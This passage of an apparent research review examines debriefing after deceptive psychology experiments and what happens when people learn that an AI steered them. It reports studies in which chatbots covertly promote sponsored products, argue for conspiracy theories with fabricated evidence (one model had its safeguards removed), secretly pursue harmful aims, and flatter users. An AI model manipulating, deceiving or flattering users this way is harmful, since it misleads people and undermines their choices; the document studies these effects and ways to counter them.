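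An earlier experiment by Lisa Zadro and colleagues suggests why telling people the truth had so little effect. Participants who knew before the game that they would be playing against a computer still felt hurt when they were left out. If people can feel rejected by what they know is a program, their distress doesn't depend on the lie, and correcting the lie won't remove it. Miketta's thesis describes a similar problem in research without deception. Viewers of deliberately disturbing film clips still had some symptoms of stress 20 days later, although much weaker than at first.

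Researchers who want to relieve distress may therefore need to do more than tell the truth. Miketta and Friese recommend treating the debriefing as a second experimental manipulation that must be at least as strong as the first. They suggest asking excluded participants to write about times when others liked and accepted them, which involves no further deception. Dimofte (2019) reported in *Affective Debriefing in Experimental Consumer Research Employing Deception* that factual debriefing failed to undo false impressions, but information with the opposite emotional tone worked. This finding comes from a conference poster, so it is best to treat it as a promising idea. Dana's psychologist could try it by giving each student who saw a low score an accurate account of something they did well on the test.

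Few researchers will know whether their participants recover until somebody tests such remedies properly. Miketta and Friese reviewed 39 studies published in 2021 that used the game of catch. In 33 of them, the researchers either didn't mention a debriefing or gave no details, and none of the 39 reported whether debriefing had worked.

### The features of an effective debriefing

The evidence best supports debriefings that are specific. Greenspan and Loftus's students gave up the false detail about the camera but kept the one about the jacket, and in the experiment with 896 people, fact-checks worked but a general warning did not. A researcher should identify each false statement, say what is true and show how she knows. This is easy for a random score or an invented childhood event, but much harder when a deception has left a vague impression, such as that a group of people is untrustworthy.

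A debriefing should also explain how the deception worked. Students in Ross and colleagues' study lost their false beliefs about themselves when they learned how such beliefs survive, an explanation that helps people notice the reasons they have come up with to support a false result. McFarland's students lost theirs when they learned that the test was fake, which removed a reason for taking the result seriously. Researchers can combine the two explanations.

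The case for debriefing promptly is based more on reasoning than on experiments. If people invent explanations for a false belief, each extra day gives them time to invent more and to act on them. A student who drops a course because of a false score also has a motive to keep believing the score, since otherwise she dropped the course for nothing. But an early debriefing was not enough by itself in Clayton and colleagues' work, and none of these experiments compared debriefing after half an hour with debriefing after ten weeks.

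Active acknowledgement has worked only when combined with a fact-check. It probably makes people read the correction, which helps in online surveys, where many would otherwise click through without reading. It does much less to change how people feel. All of the excluded students confirmed that nobody had rejected them, but they still felt worse.

The psychologist could apply all of this in about ten minutes. As soon as Dana puts the puzzle down, the psychologist shows her the program that picked the score and explains that it ignored her answers. She warns Dana that she may already have thought of reasons why the score was right, and asks her to name one. Then she asks Dana to say in her own words what the score reveals about her, which is nothing. If Dana still seems upset, the psychologist stays and talks to her.

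We don't know whether this would protect Dana for long, because most of the follow-ups described here came within about a week. One exception is *Fool me twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020), which followed up with 630 people six months after debriefing them about invented political news stories. Another is a 2021 study by Aileen Oeberst and colleagues, summarised by Greene and colleagues, which followed its participants for a year. Interviewers pressed some of them hard to remember invented childhood events, and about 60% of that group still accepted the events after the researchers explained how false memories form. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 25% still accepted or remembered them. So false beliefs can fade a good deal over time, though some last at least a year.

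Researchers rarely check later whether a debriefing worked. Greene and colleagues cite a review of misinformation research from 2016 to 2021 in which fewer than 1% of papers reported doing so. Dana's psychologist could do it easily. The slips that let students withdraw their data by record number could also give the address of a short, anonymous online survey that asks them to rate their own reasoning ability a month later. If students who saw low scores still rate themselves lower than those who saw high scores, she will know that her debriefing was too weak.

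## What happens when people learn that an AI has steered them?

People who learn that an AI has steered them usually think less of its advice, but most of those who wanted what it recommended still want it. Whether their beliefs recover seems to depend on how much detail they get, since a general warning has little effect. The evidence comes from four recent projects in which researchers had an AI push people towards a book, a belief or an opinion, and told at least some of them about it before, during or after the conversation.

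### Keeping the book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a Kindle book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, but the researchers paid them its price in cash instead because of a logistical problem after data collection. For each participant, the researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so these books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

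Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others asked a chatbot for recommendations. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. The researchers also tested two variants of the persuasive chatbot, one with an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one with instructions to hide what it was doing.

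Of the people who used the search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, close to what chance would produce. With the persuasive chatbot, 61% did, though only 22% of its users reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions, 41% chose a sponsored book and 15% noticed a bias. The chatbot praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics most closely associated with success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats to them.

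Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. The researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it after | Switched to the dollar | Switched to the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 133 of 402 (33%) | 128 (32%) | 10 | 5 |
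| Neutral chatbot | 122 of 403 (30%) | 109 (27%) | 14 | 1 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 152 of 404 (38%) | 131 (32%) | 26 | 5 |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 155 of 400 (39%) | 135 (34%) | 23 | 3 |
| Persuasive chatbot, concealed | 154 of 403 (38%) | 133 (33%) | 24 | 3 |

After the explanation, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points with each persuasive chatbot. Across the three persuasive versions, 461 people, fewer than four in ten, had kept the book at first. Of these, 73 then took the dollar, while 11 others switched to the book, a net loss of 62, or about one in seven of those who had first kept it. The other 746 people had already taken the dollar, so even if they were angry, they had no book to give up.

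Some of the 73 would probably have changed their minds anyway, since 10 of the 133 keepers who used the search page also switched. About one in nine keepers who used the neutral chatbot switched, and the difference between that rate and the rates for the persuasive versions could be due to chance. The drop is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a chatbot had tried to persuade people. Some people may have disliked learning that a chatbot had promoted anything.

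On the other hand, the figures include people whom the chatbot failed to persuade. About 39% of those who used the ordinary persuasive version had picked a book that was not sponsored, and the explanation gave them little reason to give it up. If people had kept sponsored and other books at the same rate, and everyone who switched to the dollar had picked a sponsored book, then 26 of the roughly 93 people who had kept a sponsored book (28%) gave it up. The true share is probably between one in seven and 28%.

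The $1 bonus also hides smaller changes of opinion. In a pilot with a $2 bonus, nearly everyone took the money, so most keepers presumably valued their book at between $1 and $2. If those values were evenly spread, the number of keepers would fall by one in seven if each valued the book only about 13 cents less. It would fall just as much if a few readers were disgusted and the rest didn't care.

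Salvi and colleagues take the high share of people who kept their book as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced them. That may be right, but a person can want the book without approving of the steering. Suppose a reader asked for a crime novel, and the chatbot raved about a sponsored one and called the others slow. When she learns why, she may be furious and still want to read the novel, and taking the dollar in protest would mean giving up a book she likes. Another reader may not mind the steering but take the dollar because he now suspects that the praise was exaggerated.

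Participants who would have preferred a different book could only keep the one the chatbot had sold them or leave with a dollar. Letting participants choose again from the catalogue would have shown more directly how many wanted to undo the chatbot's influence. The sample may also have been unusually tolerant, because the researchers recruited only people who had told the survey platform Prolific that they were willing to take part in studies involving deception.

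### Correcting a false belief

Unlike a taste in books, a belief about a conspiracy theory can be wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Participants then chatted with an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

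The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. On average, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it.

The participants who had heard the case for the theory then went through a two-stage debriefing. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, to about three points below its starting level. One participant in that experiment began at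 49 on the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails, rose to 99 after the first conversation, and dropped to 10 after the second.

These results are much better than those of most debriefings in misinformation research. However, participants rated their belief again only after completing both stages, so the separate effect of the written notice is unknown. The notice may only have prepared people for the rebuttal.

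The second AI was also persuading people. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while those whom the AI first misled and then corrected ended about six points below theirs. In the second experiment, the drops were about 13 points and three points. The comparison is rough, because the correcting AI had to rebut particular claims rather than make the best case against the whole theory. But it suggests that the false claims may have still influenced even people who ended up more sceptical than they began.

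Rebuttal is also harder if the AI has told few lies. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-check rated about 6% of its claims supporting the conspiracy theories as false, down from 23% in the second experiment. Belief still rose by 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the first experiment. The AI had found facts that sounded suspicious and left out the context that explained them. A second AI would have to supply that missing context, which is harder than removing a false sentence. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment would have needed this kind of help, because the agent influenced them without misleading them.

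### Warning people about bias

A developer could warn users far more easily than it could correct every conversation, but general warnings have worked poorly. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about important social questions with an assistant that suggested sentence endings favouring one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, those who used the assistant expressed attitudes closer to its position in a survey afterwards. Most were unaware of the bias or of its influence on them. Warning them about the bias before or after the writing task did not reduce the shift.

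The labels in the book experiment had little effect either. Participants knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and they could see which ones, but 55.5% still picked one, compared with 61.2% without the labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and plausible values range from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of four, so the labels may have helped a little. Yet only 40% of these participants reported noticing any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the way the chatbot was talking. If so, the later explanation told them something the labels had not, which would also account for why as many people gave up their promoted book after hearing it in this version as in the unlabelled ones.

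A much more detailed warning worked. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice on a topic they felt unsure about, such as whether to trust companies with their data. The AI secretly pursued a harmful aim related to the topic. For example, it might recommend risky decisions to someone who asked about managing money. Each person sent seven to ten messages.

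About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, a notice appeared warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifying the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting the participant, and the hidden motive it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the AI's behaviour across the conversation.

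Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points on a 0–100 scale towards the belief the AI was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The remaining shift was small but probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.2 points. Some of it may have happened during the first three replies, before participants had seen any warning.

The AI had to choose its tactic and hidden motive before writing each reply, and DISARM's interface read that plan, which an ordinary warning system could not do. The researchers also tried having a separate AI identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. For now, a warning this specific probably requires the cooperation of whoever runs the manipulative AI, and a company that hides advertising in its chatbot's advice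 is unlikely to give it.

### Why the warnings had different effects

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Before or after writing | No reduction in the attitude shift |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, which carry labels | Before and during shopping | No significant fall in sponsored choices |
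| Smith and colleagues | Which phrases are manipulative, how they work and what motive they may serve | During the conversation | 78% less belief shift |
| Costello and colleagues | Which claims were false, and why | After the conversation | Belief fell below its starting point |

DISARM showed people what the AI was doing but supplied no facts about data privacy or money, leaving them to work out what to believe. Its results therefore don't fit the explanation that correcting facts works and merely announcing a bias does not, though the results for conspiracy theories and the writing assistant do.

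How specific the information was explains more of the results. DISARM pointed to a phrase, and the second AI in the conspiracy experiments to a claim, so people knew what to discount. A person who hears only that an assistant is biased has to guess which sentences to distrust and by how much. The woman comparing two job offers would learn little from a notice that her assistant may favour some employers, and much more from one that named the employer and showed how its payments had shaped the answer. The false memories in Greenspan and Loftus's study followed the same pattern.

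People's replies to the AI give some hint of how the detail helped. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM users. About 41% showed no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% accused the AI of having an agenda. The more often people went along with the AI, the further they tended to move towards its aim, while people who argued with the advice tended to move less. Accusing the AI was not clearly linked to which way people moved. Perhaps the highlighted phrases helped by giving people something to argue with. But people who are hard to persuade may also argue more, and the researchers did not assign anyone a way of responding.

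The motive that people learned about may also have mattered. DISARM users read that the chatbot could be manipulative and might have a hidden incentive, which is more alarming than the word "sponsored", which people see every day in search results. Someone who learns that a writing assistant favours one side of a political question can reasonably decide that it favours the right side. Fact-checks can't settle most such questions, whereas a rebuttal can show that a particular piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is fabricated.

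Timing can't be the main reason, because the shoppers saw their labels throughout and some of the writers got their warning in advance. It may still contribute, because DISARM interrupted people before they had finished forming an opinion, while a debriefing has to change an opinion they already hold.

Writing probably makes an influence harder to remove. Using the writing assistant shifted people's attitudes more than reading the same suggestions did, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the effect to people working the biased views into their own text. People who have written an argument may go on believing it for the same reason that participants in perseverance experiments kept beliefs they had explained. But labels also hardly helped the shoppers, who wrote no essays, so a warning can fail without any writing. DISARM users did write, but they composed their own replies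 and could use them to disagree, whereas autocomplete users finish a sentence by accepting the AI's words.

Finally, the researchers measured different things. A belief on a scale from 0 to 100 can move by two points, but a shopper either picks a sponsored book or doesn't. If labels made every sponsored book slightly less attractive, only nearly undecided shoppers would choose differently. This may explain some of the gap between DISARM and the book labels, but it can't explain the gap between DISARM and the writing assistant, because both of those teams measured opinions.

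The most likely explanation is that a disclosure helps when it tells people which part of a message to distrust and gives them a good reason. This is a hypothesis that fits the results, but none of the four projects tested it, and they differed in their topics, AI systems and participants as well as their warnings. Smith and colleagues also tested all of DISARM's features together, so they can't tell whether the tags, the explanations or the summary helped. A direct test could use the writing assistant. Half the participants would read that it is biased, and the other half would see each slanted suggestion highlighted as it appeared, with the reason for the highlight.

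### Opinions of the advice

Before people learn that an AI has influenced them, their opinion of it can be badly misleading. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants whose AI argued for the theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the AI as more collaborative, than participants whose AI argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more. In the book experiment, people enjoyed the session more with a chatbot than with the search page, even when the chatbot was secretly selling to them. A developer that surveyed these users before telling them about the influence would conclude that they were happy with the AI.

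After the conversations in the DISARM experiment, the researchers told both groups that the AI had deliberately used manipulative tactics and revealed its hidden aim. Participants rated the advice before and after this explanation, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Opinion of the advice | No warnings: before → after | DISARM: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
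| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| Would act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

Opinions of the advice worsened in both groups after the final explanation. On accuracy, balance and bias, they worsened more among people who had received no warnings, which makes sense because all of this was news to them. More surprisingly, on all five questions, these people still rated the advice more favourably after the explanation than DISARM users had rated it before.

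One possible reason is that a late explanation has to change an opinion people have already formed. Another is that the AI had persuaded many of them, and advice seems more accurate to someone who agrees with it. The researchers took their last belief rating before the explanation, so we don't know whether the people whose beliefs moved 15 points moved back when they learned why.

Participants also became more wary of AI systems in general. In both groups, fewer were comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it, and they rated assistants as less honest about their aims. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell clearly only among DISARM users, from 4.6 to 4.2. Some of this caution is sensible, but participants had used one AI that researchers built to manipulate them, and they may now be too suspicious of others.

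### Three measures of endorsement

When people learn that an AI has steered them, their choice, their belief and their rating of the advice can each change without the others. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he needs a paid scheduling app, and the assistant, which earns a commission, persuades him that free ones are unreliable. He buys the app and later learns about the commission. He might keep the app because he has already set it up, but stop believing that free apps are unreliable and rate the advice as biased. A researcher who looked only at his choice would conclude that he endorsed the influence, despite the change in his belief and his low opinion of the advice.

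None of these three measures replaces asking him directly whether he objects, because each is narrower than the question in the test. His choice shows whether he wants the app at its price, and his belief shows what he now thinks about free apps. His rating comes closest, since it concerns the advice itself, but he might not mind that the advice was biased. He might laugh at the commission and say that everybody has to earn a living.

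After the explanation, participants in the DISARM experiment answered a question roughly like this one, rating how morally wrong the AI's hidden incentive was and giving their reasons. Smith and colleagues collected these answers for exploratory purposes and left them out of their paper. But the question was about the AI's motive, and a participant could condemn the motive without feeling wronged, particularly if the AI had failed to persuade her.

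The answers could also change with time. In all four projects, the researchers took their measurements during the session or right after the task. A belief that looks corrected after ten minutes may return, because people might forget the rebuttal but remember the claim. People's opinions of the steering could change too, for example if a reader finishes the sponsored book and loves it.

Researchers could fill most of these gaps with one fairly simple experiment. An AI would argue for a false claim, and participants would then receive a notice that it had misled them, a rebuttal of its claims, or both. Everyone would rate their belief in the claim and say whether they objected to what the AI had done, then answer the same questions a month later. About 400 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between a notice and a rebuttal, judging by how much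 belief changes varied in Costello and colleagues' first experiment.

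## Can approval given afterwards justify the influence?

Approval given afterwards can be good evidence that an influence did no harm, and sometimes that the person would have agreed to it. It can't be consent, because the person can no longer choose whether to be influenced. It is also weak evidence if the influence itself produced the approval. An AI that is good at changing people's minds may also be good at making them approve of the change.

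### Four things "I don't mind" could mean

Dana, the student who saw a false low score, learns the truth and tells the psychologist she doesn't mind. Her answer could mean four things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Dana's approval as | In her words | What the psychologist can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of no harm | "I'm fine" | The study probably did Dana no harm that she can notice |
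| Evidence that she would have agreed | "I'd have done it anyway" | Similar students would probably accept the same study |
| Forgiveness | "I don't hold it against you" | Dana bears no grudge about something she thinks was wrong |
| Consent | "Yes, keep my data" | The psychologist may do what Dana could still have refused |

Dana knows better than anyone whether she is upset, but she is a worse judge of effects she can't see, such as a lingering belief that she reasons badly. Even if she wasn't harmed, she may still have grounds to complain, as a tenant does when her landlord lets himself into her flat every week and touches nothing.

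When a participant says after debriefing that she would have agreed to the study, her claim is less reliable than it sounds, because she now knows how the study turned out. Suppose an adviser secretly bets the rent money of 100 clients, each with a 90% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of losing it. About 90 clients will be delighted, including many who would have refused the bet. A researcher who exposes participants to a small risk of serious harm can also get high approval, because most of them will be unharmed.

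If Dana forgives the psychologist, she must think there was something to forgive, so her forgiveness isn't evidence that the psychologist acted rightly. Um attributes such forgiveness to generosity and says a researcher has no grounds for complaint if the participant withholds it. He also thinks an apology is insincere if the researcher planned it along with the lie. That seems too strict, since people can sincerely regret what they had good reason to do.

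Dana can give real consent only to what can still be decided. She can let the psychologist keep her puzzle time, but she can't authorise a lie she has already believed. Agency law does allow approval after the fact, but only when the person approving can still refuse. If an employee signs a contract without authority, her employer can ratify it later, and courts generally treat it as authorised from the start. The employer must know the important facts, though, and if he rejects the contract, it doesn't bind him. Dana can't undo the half hour she spent believing the score. Later approval comes closest to consent when people can still undo everything, as when an assistant has drafted an email and nobody has sent it.

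### Milgram's defence and its critics

Milgram held that his obedience experiments were morally justified mainly because participants judged them acceptable. In *Subject Reaction* (1977), he called participants' reactions the neglected factor in the ethics of experimentation. More than four in five had said they were glad to have taken part, so participants did not seem to share the offence his critics took on their behalf.

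Approval given after an act can't have been the reason for it. Milgram could have relied on approval only by using early participants' reactions to predict later ones, which is a sensible way to decide whether to continue a study. He had little basis for this, because he sent out the questionnaire only after the last session. While the experiments were running, most of the people whose approval he later cited didn't know what they would be approving.

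The psychologist Diana Baumrind criticised Milgram's experiments in 1964. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she accepted that medical research must sometimes harm people because nothing else will produce the results. She thought social psychology couldn't use this excuse because it was unlikely to save lives. She also saw few parallels between Milgram's laboratory and the Nazi death camps. Milgram denied that participants had been severely traumatised and said few had felt more tension than a nail-biting viewer of a Hitchcock thriller. The Open University's *The case for the defence* calls this comparison rather disingenuous.

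Herrera (2001) recounts in *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'* that Baumrind also objected to "inflicted insight", her term for what participants found out about themselves. A man who pressed the last switch learned something he had never asked to know. If he later says he is glad, he has probably come to terms with the knowledge and may have gained from it, but that doesn't show that Milgram was entitled to force it on him.

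In 1977 the philosopher Steven Patten posed a dilemma that Pigden and Gillet describe and try to refute in *Milgram, Method and Morality*. Patten argued that Milgram's experiments reveal something alarming only if the obedient participants acted wrongly. They believed they were causing suffering for the sake of science, but Milgram caused real distress for the same reason. If he can defend himself by saying that the distress did no lasting harm, his participants can say the same about the shocks. So either Milgram acted wrongly too, or his participants did nothing wrong and he discovered little.

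Pigden and Gillet answer that the two cases differ. The learner's cries, his heart complaint and the voltage labels gave participants evidence that he was in danger, whereas Milgram had no evidence that he was doing participants lasting damage. The learner was strapped down, while participants could end their distress by refusing to go on. Participants might also learn something valuable about themselves, but nobody is improved by electric shocks. These differences are real, but the woman whom the experimenter urged 26 times to continue may not have felt free to stop.

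None of this shows that a participant's later approval can justify an experiment. If the learner had really received the shocks and had written a year later that he was glad to have served science, nobody would conclude that the teacher had been right to continue while the learner was demanding to be let out. For the same reason, the teacher's later gladness can't by itself justify what Milgram did to him.

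### The choice that debriefing can't restore

Um doubts that any debriefing can solve this problem, because deception is hard or impossible to undo and a researcher can't know whether someone is willing to take part without asking her. He compares this to taking a person's money, which may be acceptable if she has agreed but is theft if she never had the chance to say no. He also thinks that extra payment can offset a harm but not disrespect, and that offering it may add an insult by treating the participant's rights as having a price.

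Pigden and Gillet make the strongest case on the other side. They start from the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that a liar gains power over the person he deceives and fails to respect her as someone who makes her own decisions. They argue that Milgram gave this power back after about twenty minutes, and that participants who had discovered they might torture a stranger on command were better prepared to resist such commands in future. In their view, a participant who ended up freer than before, and had done nothing irrevocable while deceived, had no grounds to complain of a lack of respect.

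Milgram has been compared to the biblical prophet Nathan, who told King David an invented story about a rich man who took a poor man's only sheep. David condemned the rich man, and Nathan replied that David was that man, since he had taken another man's wife and arranged her husband's death. The lie led David to see a painful truth that he needed to see.

This defence assumes a prompt and honest debriefing, which about three quarters of Milgram's participants didn't get. The defence is doubtful even for those who did. Someone who locks a stranger in a library for an afternoon may release her better informed and with more options than before. She may even thank him, but he still had no right to lock her in. Greater freedom later is a benefit, and Um argues that a benefit doesn't cancel the wrong of taking away a choice.

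Barbara Nicholas, who commented on the paper, asked what right Milgram had to enlighten people against their will. Pigden and Gillet reply that everybody in a liberal society has this right, because nobody is entitled to protection from criticism. But most critics tell people unpleasant truths without lying to them first. Pigden and Gillet also concede that a modern ethics committee would be right to reject the experiments, since no usable rule could allow them while excluding most other deceptions. Their argument might justify one past experiment, but it is little help to anyone deciding in advance which influences to permit.

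Herrera's defence of deceptive research is more modest. He writes that many studies have found little evidence that deception bothers participants, and he wants critics who allege harm to produce evidence. He thinks a participant who knows that researchers are withholding or misrepresenting something keeps her autonomy, as does a patient who accepts an anaesthetic. He finds it paternalistic to stop people from accepting such terms. This is a good argument for prior agreement to deception, but it doesn't show that later approval can replace it, because the patient agrees before she is anaesthetised.

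Um is therefore right about what debriefing can't restore. When the value of the research justifies a deception, participants' approval shows only that the deception burdened them little.

### When the influence has shaped the judge

The psychologist lied to Dana about her score but didn't try to change her opinion of lying. If an AI changes what someone believes or values, however, it may also change what she thinks of having been influenced.

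In Anthropic's experiment, a coin toss decided which option was assigned to the agent. Analysts chose that option 86% of the time, against about 50% without its influence. If the agent never turned an analyst against its option, then 36 of every 86 choices of that option, or about 42%, would have gone the other way without the agent's influence. An analyst who learns about the coin toss might say that the agent steered her to the right answer, but she might well have said the same about the opposite answer if the coin had landed the other way. Her approval is therefore weak evidence of which answer was better.

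The philosopher John Rawls used a similar symmetry in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined two people with opposed religious or philosophical beliefs and a psychological process that would convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes. Both would eventually accept their new beliefs sincerely, but Rawls thought it would still be wrong to put them through the process. If later approval were enough to justify a conversion, it would justify converting them in either direction.

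A simple calculation shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose an influence is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90% of people would later approve of a good one but only 30% of a bad one. One person's approval then raises the probability that the influence was good from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If the bad influence also persuades people to approve of it, so that 85% do, the probability rises only to

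0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) = 51%.

People readily defend a result they didn't choose. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to give them the other one. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing details that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness". They later used a similar trick to reverse statements in a survey of moral opinions, and many people argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

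These participants gave their reasons before they learned that the photographs had been swapped, so they weren't endorsing the deception in hindsight. But the experiments show that a person can give fluent, sincere reasons for a view that isn't hers. Once the experimenter admits to the swap, the participant can at least look at both photographs again. Someone whose opinion has drifted over weeks of conversation with an assistant usually has no record of her original opinion.

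### What AI users approve of

An assistant can win approval by agreeing with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed users' existing beliefs and their view of themselves, with one that didn't. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, in both hypothetical cases and live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic AI's ability and moral integrity more. If somebody later asks them whether that AI treated them properly, their answer may reflect an opinion of it that flattery has already improved.

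*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude. The team, which included Anthropic employees, had an AI model look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions and messages. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

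The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or accepted its moral judgement and then showed signs that this went against their own values.

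The low ratings prove little, because the model identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying. In one group of about 50 such cases, some users had ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the belief. People who never find out that they were misled have no reason to regret it. However, the data can't show that the distortion caused the high ratings. People who come for confirmation may be easier to please, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer.

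Training an assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts and a preference model, a program that predicts how people would score answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

The users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted said things like "it wasn't me". Many had just been rejected or blocked, or had made a quarrel worse. They were reacting to the outcome, and nobody had explained how the AI had influenced what they said. If the same message had won back a partner, the sender might have been delighted.

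Outcomes are still a useful check, because an assistant can't easily fake them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, based a training method on this idea. Developers commonly train assistants on ratings that people give straight after an answer, when they have to guess how things will turn out. Let *U*(*s*; *θ*) be the value of an outcome *s* to a user with preferences *θ*. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

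immediate feedback = the average of *U*(*s*; *θ*) over the outcomes the user now expects,

hindsight feedback = the average of *U*(*s*; *θ*) over outcomes forecast without the assistant's claims.

An assistant that falsely says a television has 8K resolution raises the immediate feedback but not the hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on each kind, using simulated shoppers, and tested both on 200 people. Each person shopped for an item that met an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about it. People then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their items.

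| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their approval didn't show which had served them better. They could tell once they learned one fact about the purchase.

The method is limited here because it holds preferences fixed. The same *θ* appears in both formulas, and the researchers assigned the requirement in the experiment, so the chatbot couldn't change it. A real assistant could persuade a shopper that she doesn't need 8K. She would then be content with the cheaper television in hindsight too, whether or not the advice was good. Learning the outcome can correct a false belief, but she can't learn from it whether she should have kept her old preference.

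### Education and therapy

Approval can count even when the influence changed the person giving it. Otherwise, nobody's approval of their own education would count. A woman who has studied music for ten years hears things in a string quartet that she couldn't hear before, and she relies on that trained hearing when she judges her training. A man who has recovered from depression approves of his therapy partly because he no longer thinks everything is pointless. It would be absurd to ignore their approval, so the objection needs to be narrower.

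Good education also gives people the means to criticize it. A student who learns statistics can find mistakes in her lecturer's papers, and plenty of graduates think their course was a waste of time. Their complaints make other graduates' approval more credible, because they show that the course doesn't produce approval automatically. For the same reason, a sect's school that every former pupil praises is more suspicious than one that a few former pupils resent.

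Outsiders can also check some of the results. The recovered patient's sister can see that he gets up in the morning and goes to work, whatever she thinks of therapy. He probably asked for help, knew roughly what the therapist was trying to change, and could have stopped going. Schoolchildren have much less choice, but their parents can at least read the syllabus.

Therapists differ in how much they try to direct a patient's change. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose therapy aimed to help people recognise their own values and act on them. They warn that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's may disempower the user, even if the aim is to help. But they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. By their definition, a patient who follows his doctor's advice isn't disempowered if the doctor acts in what the patient considers his own best interest.

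In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists led patients to "recover" memories of childhood abuse that had never happened. Some patients believed these memories for years before retracting them, and some sued. The patients had agreed to therapy and could have left, but while they believed the memories, their approval of the therapist did very little to justify the therapist's influence.

### When approval carries weight

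Paul and Tom each ask an AI assistant for help with stress. Without telling them, it keeps steering Paul towards giving up smoking and Tom towards breaking with his brother. A year later, both have done so. They then learn about the steering and say they are glad. Neither man consented to it, but their approval could still be evidence that the assistant served them well. That approval deserves more weight if it meets four conditions.

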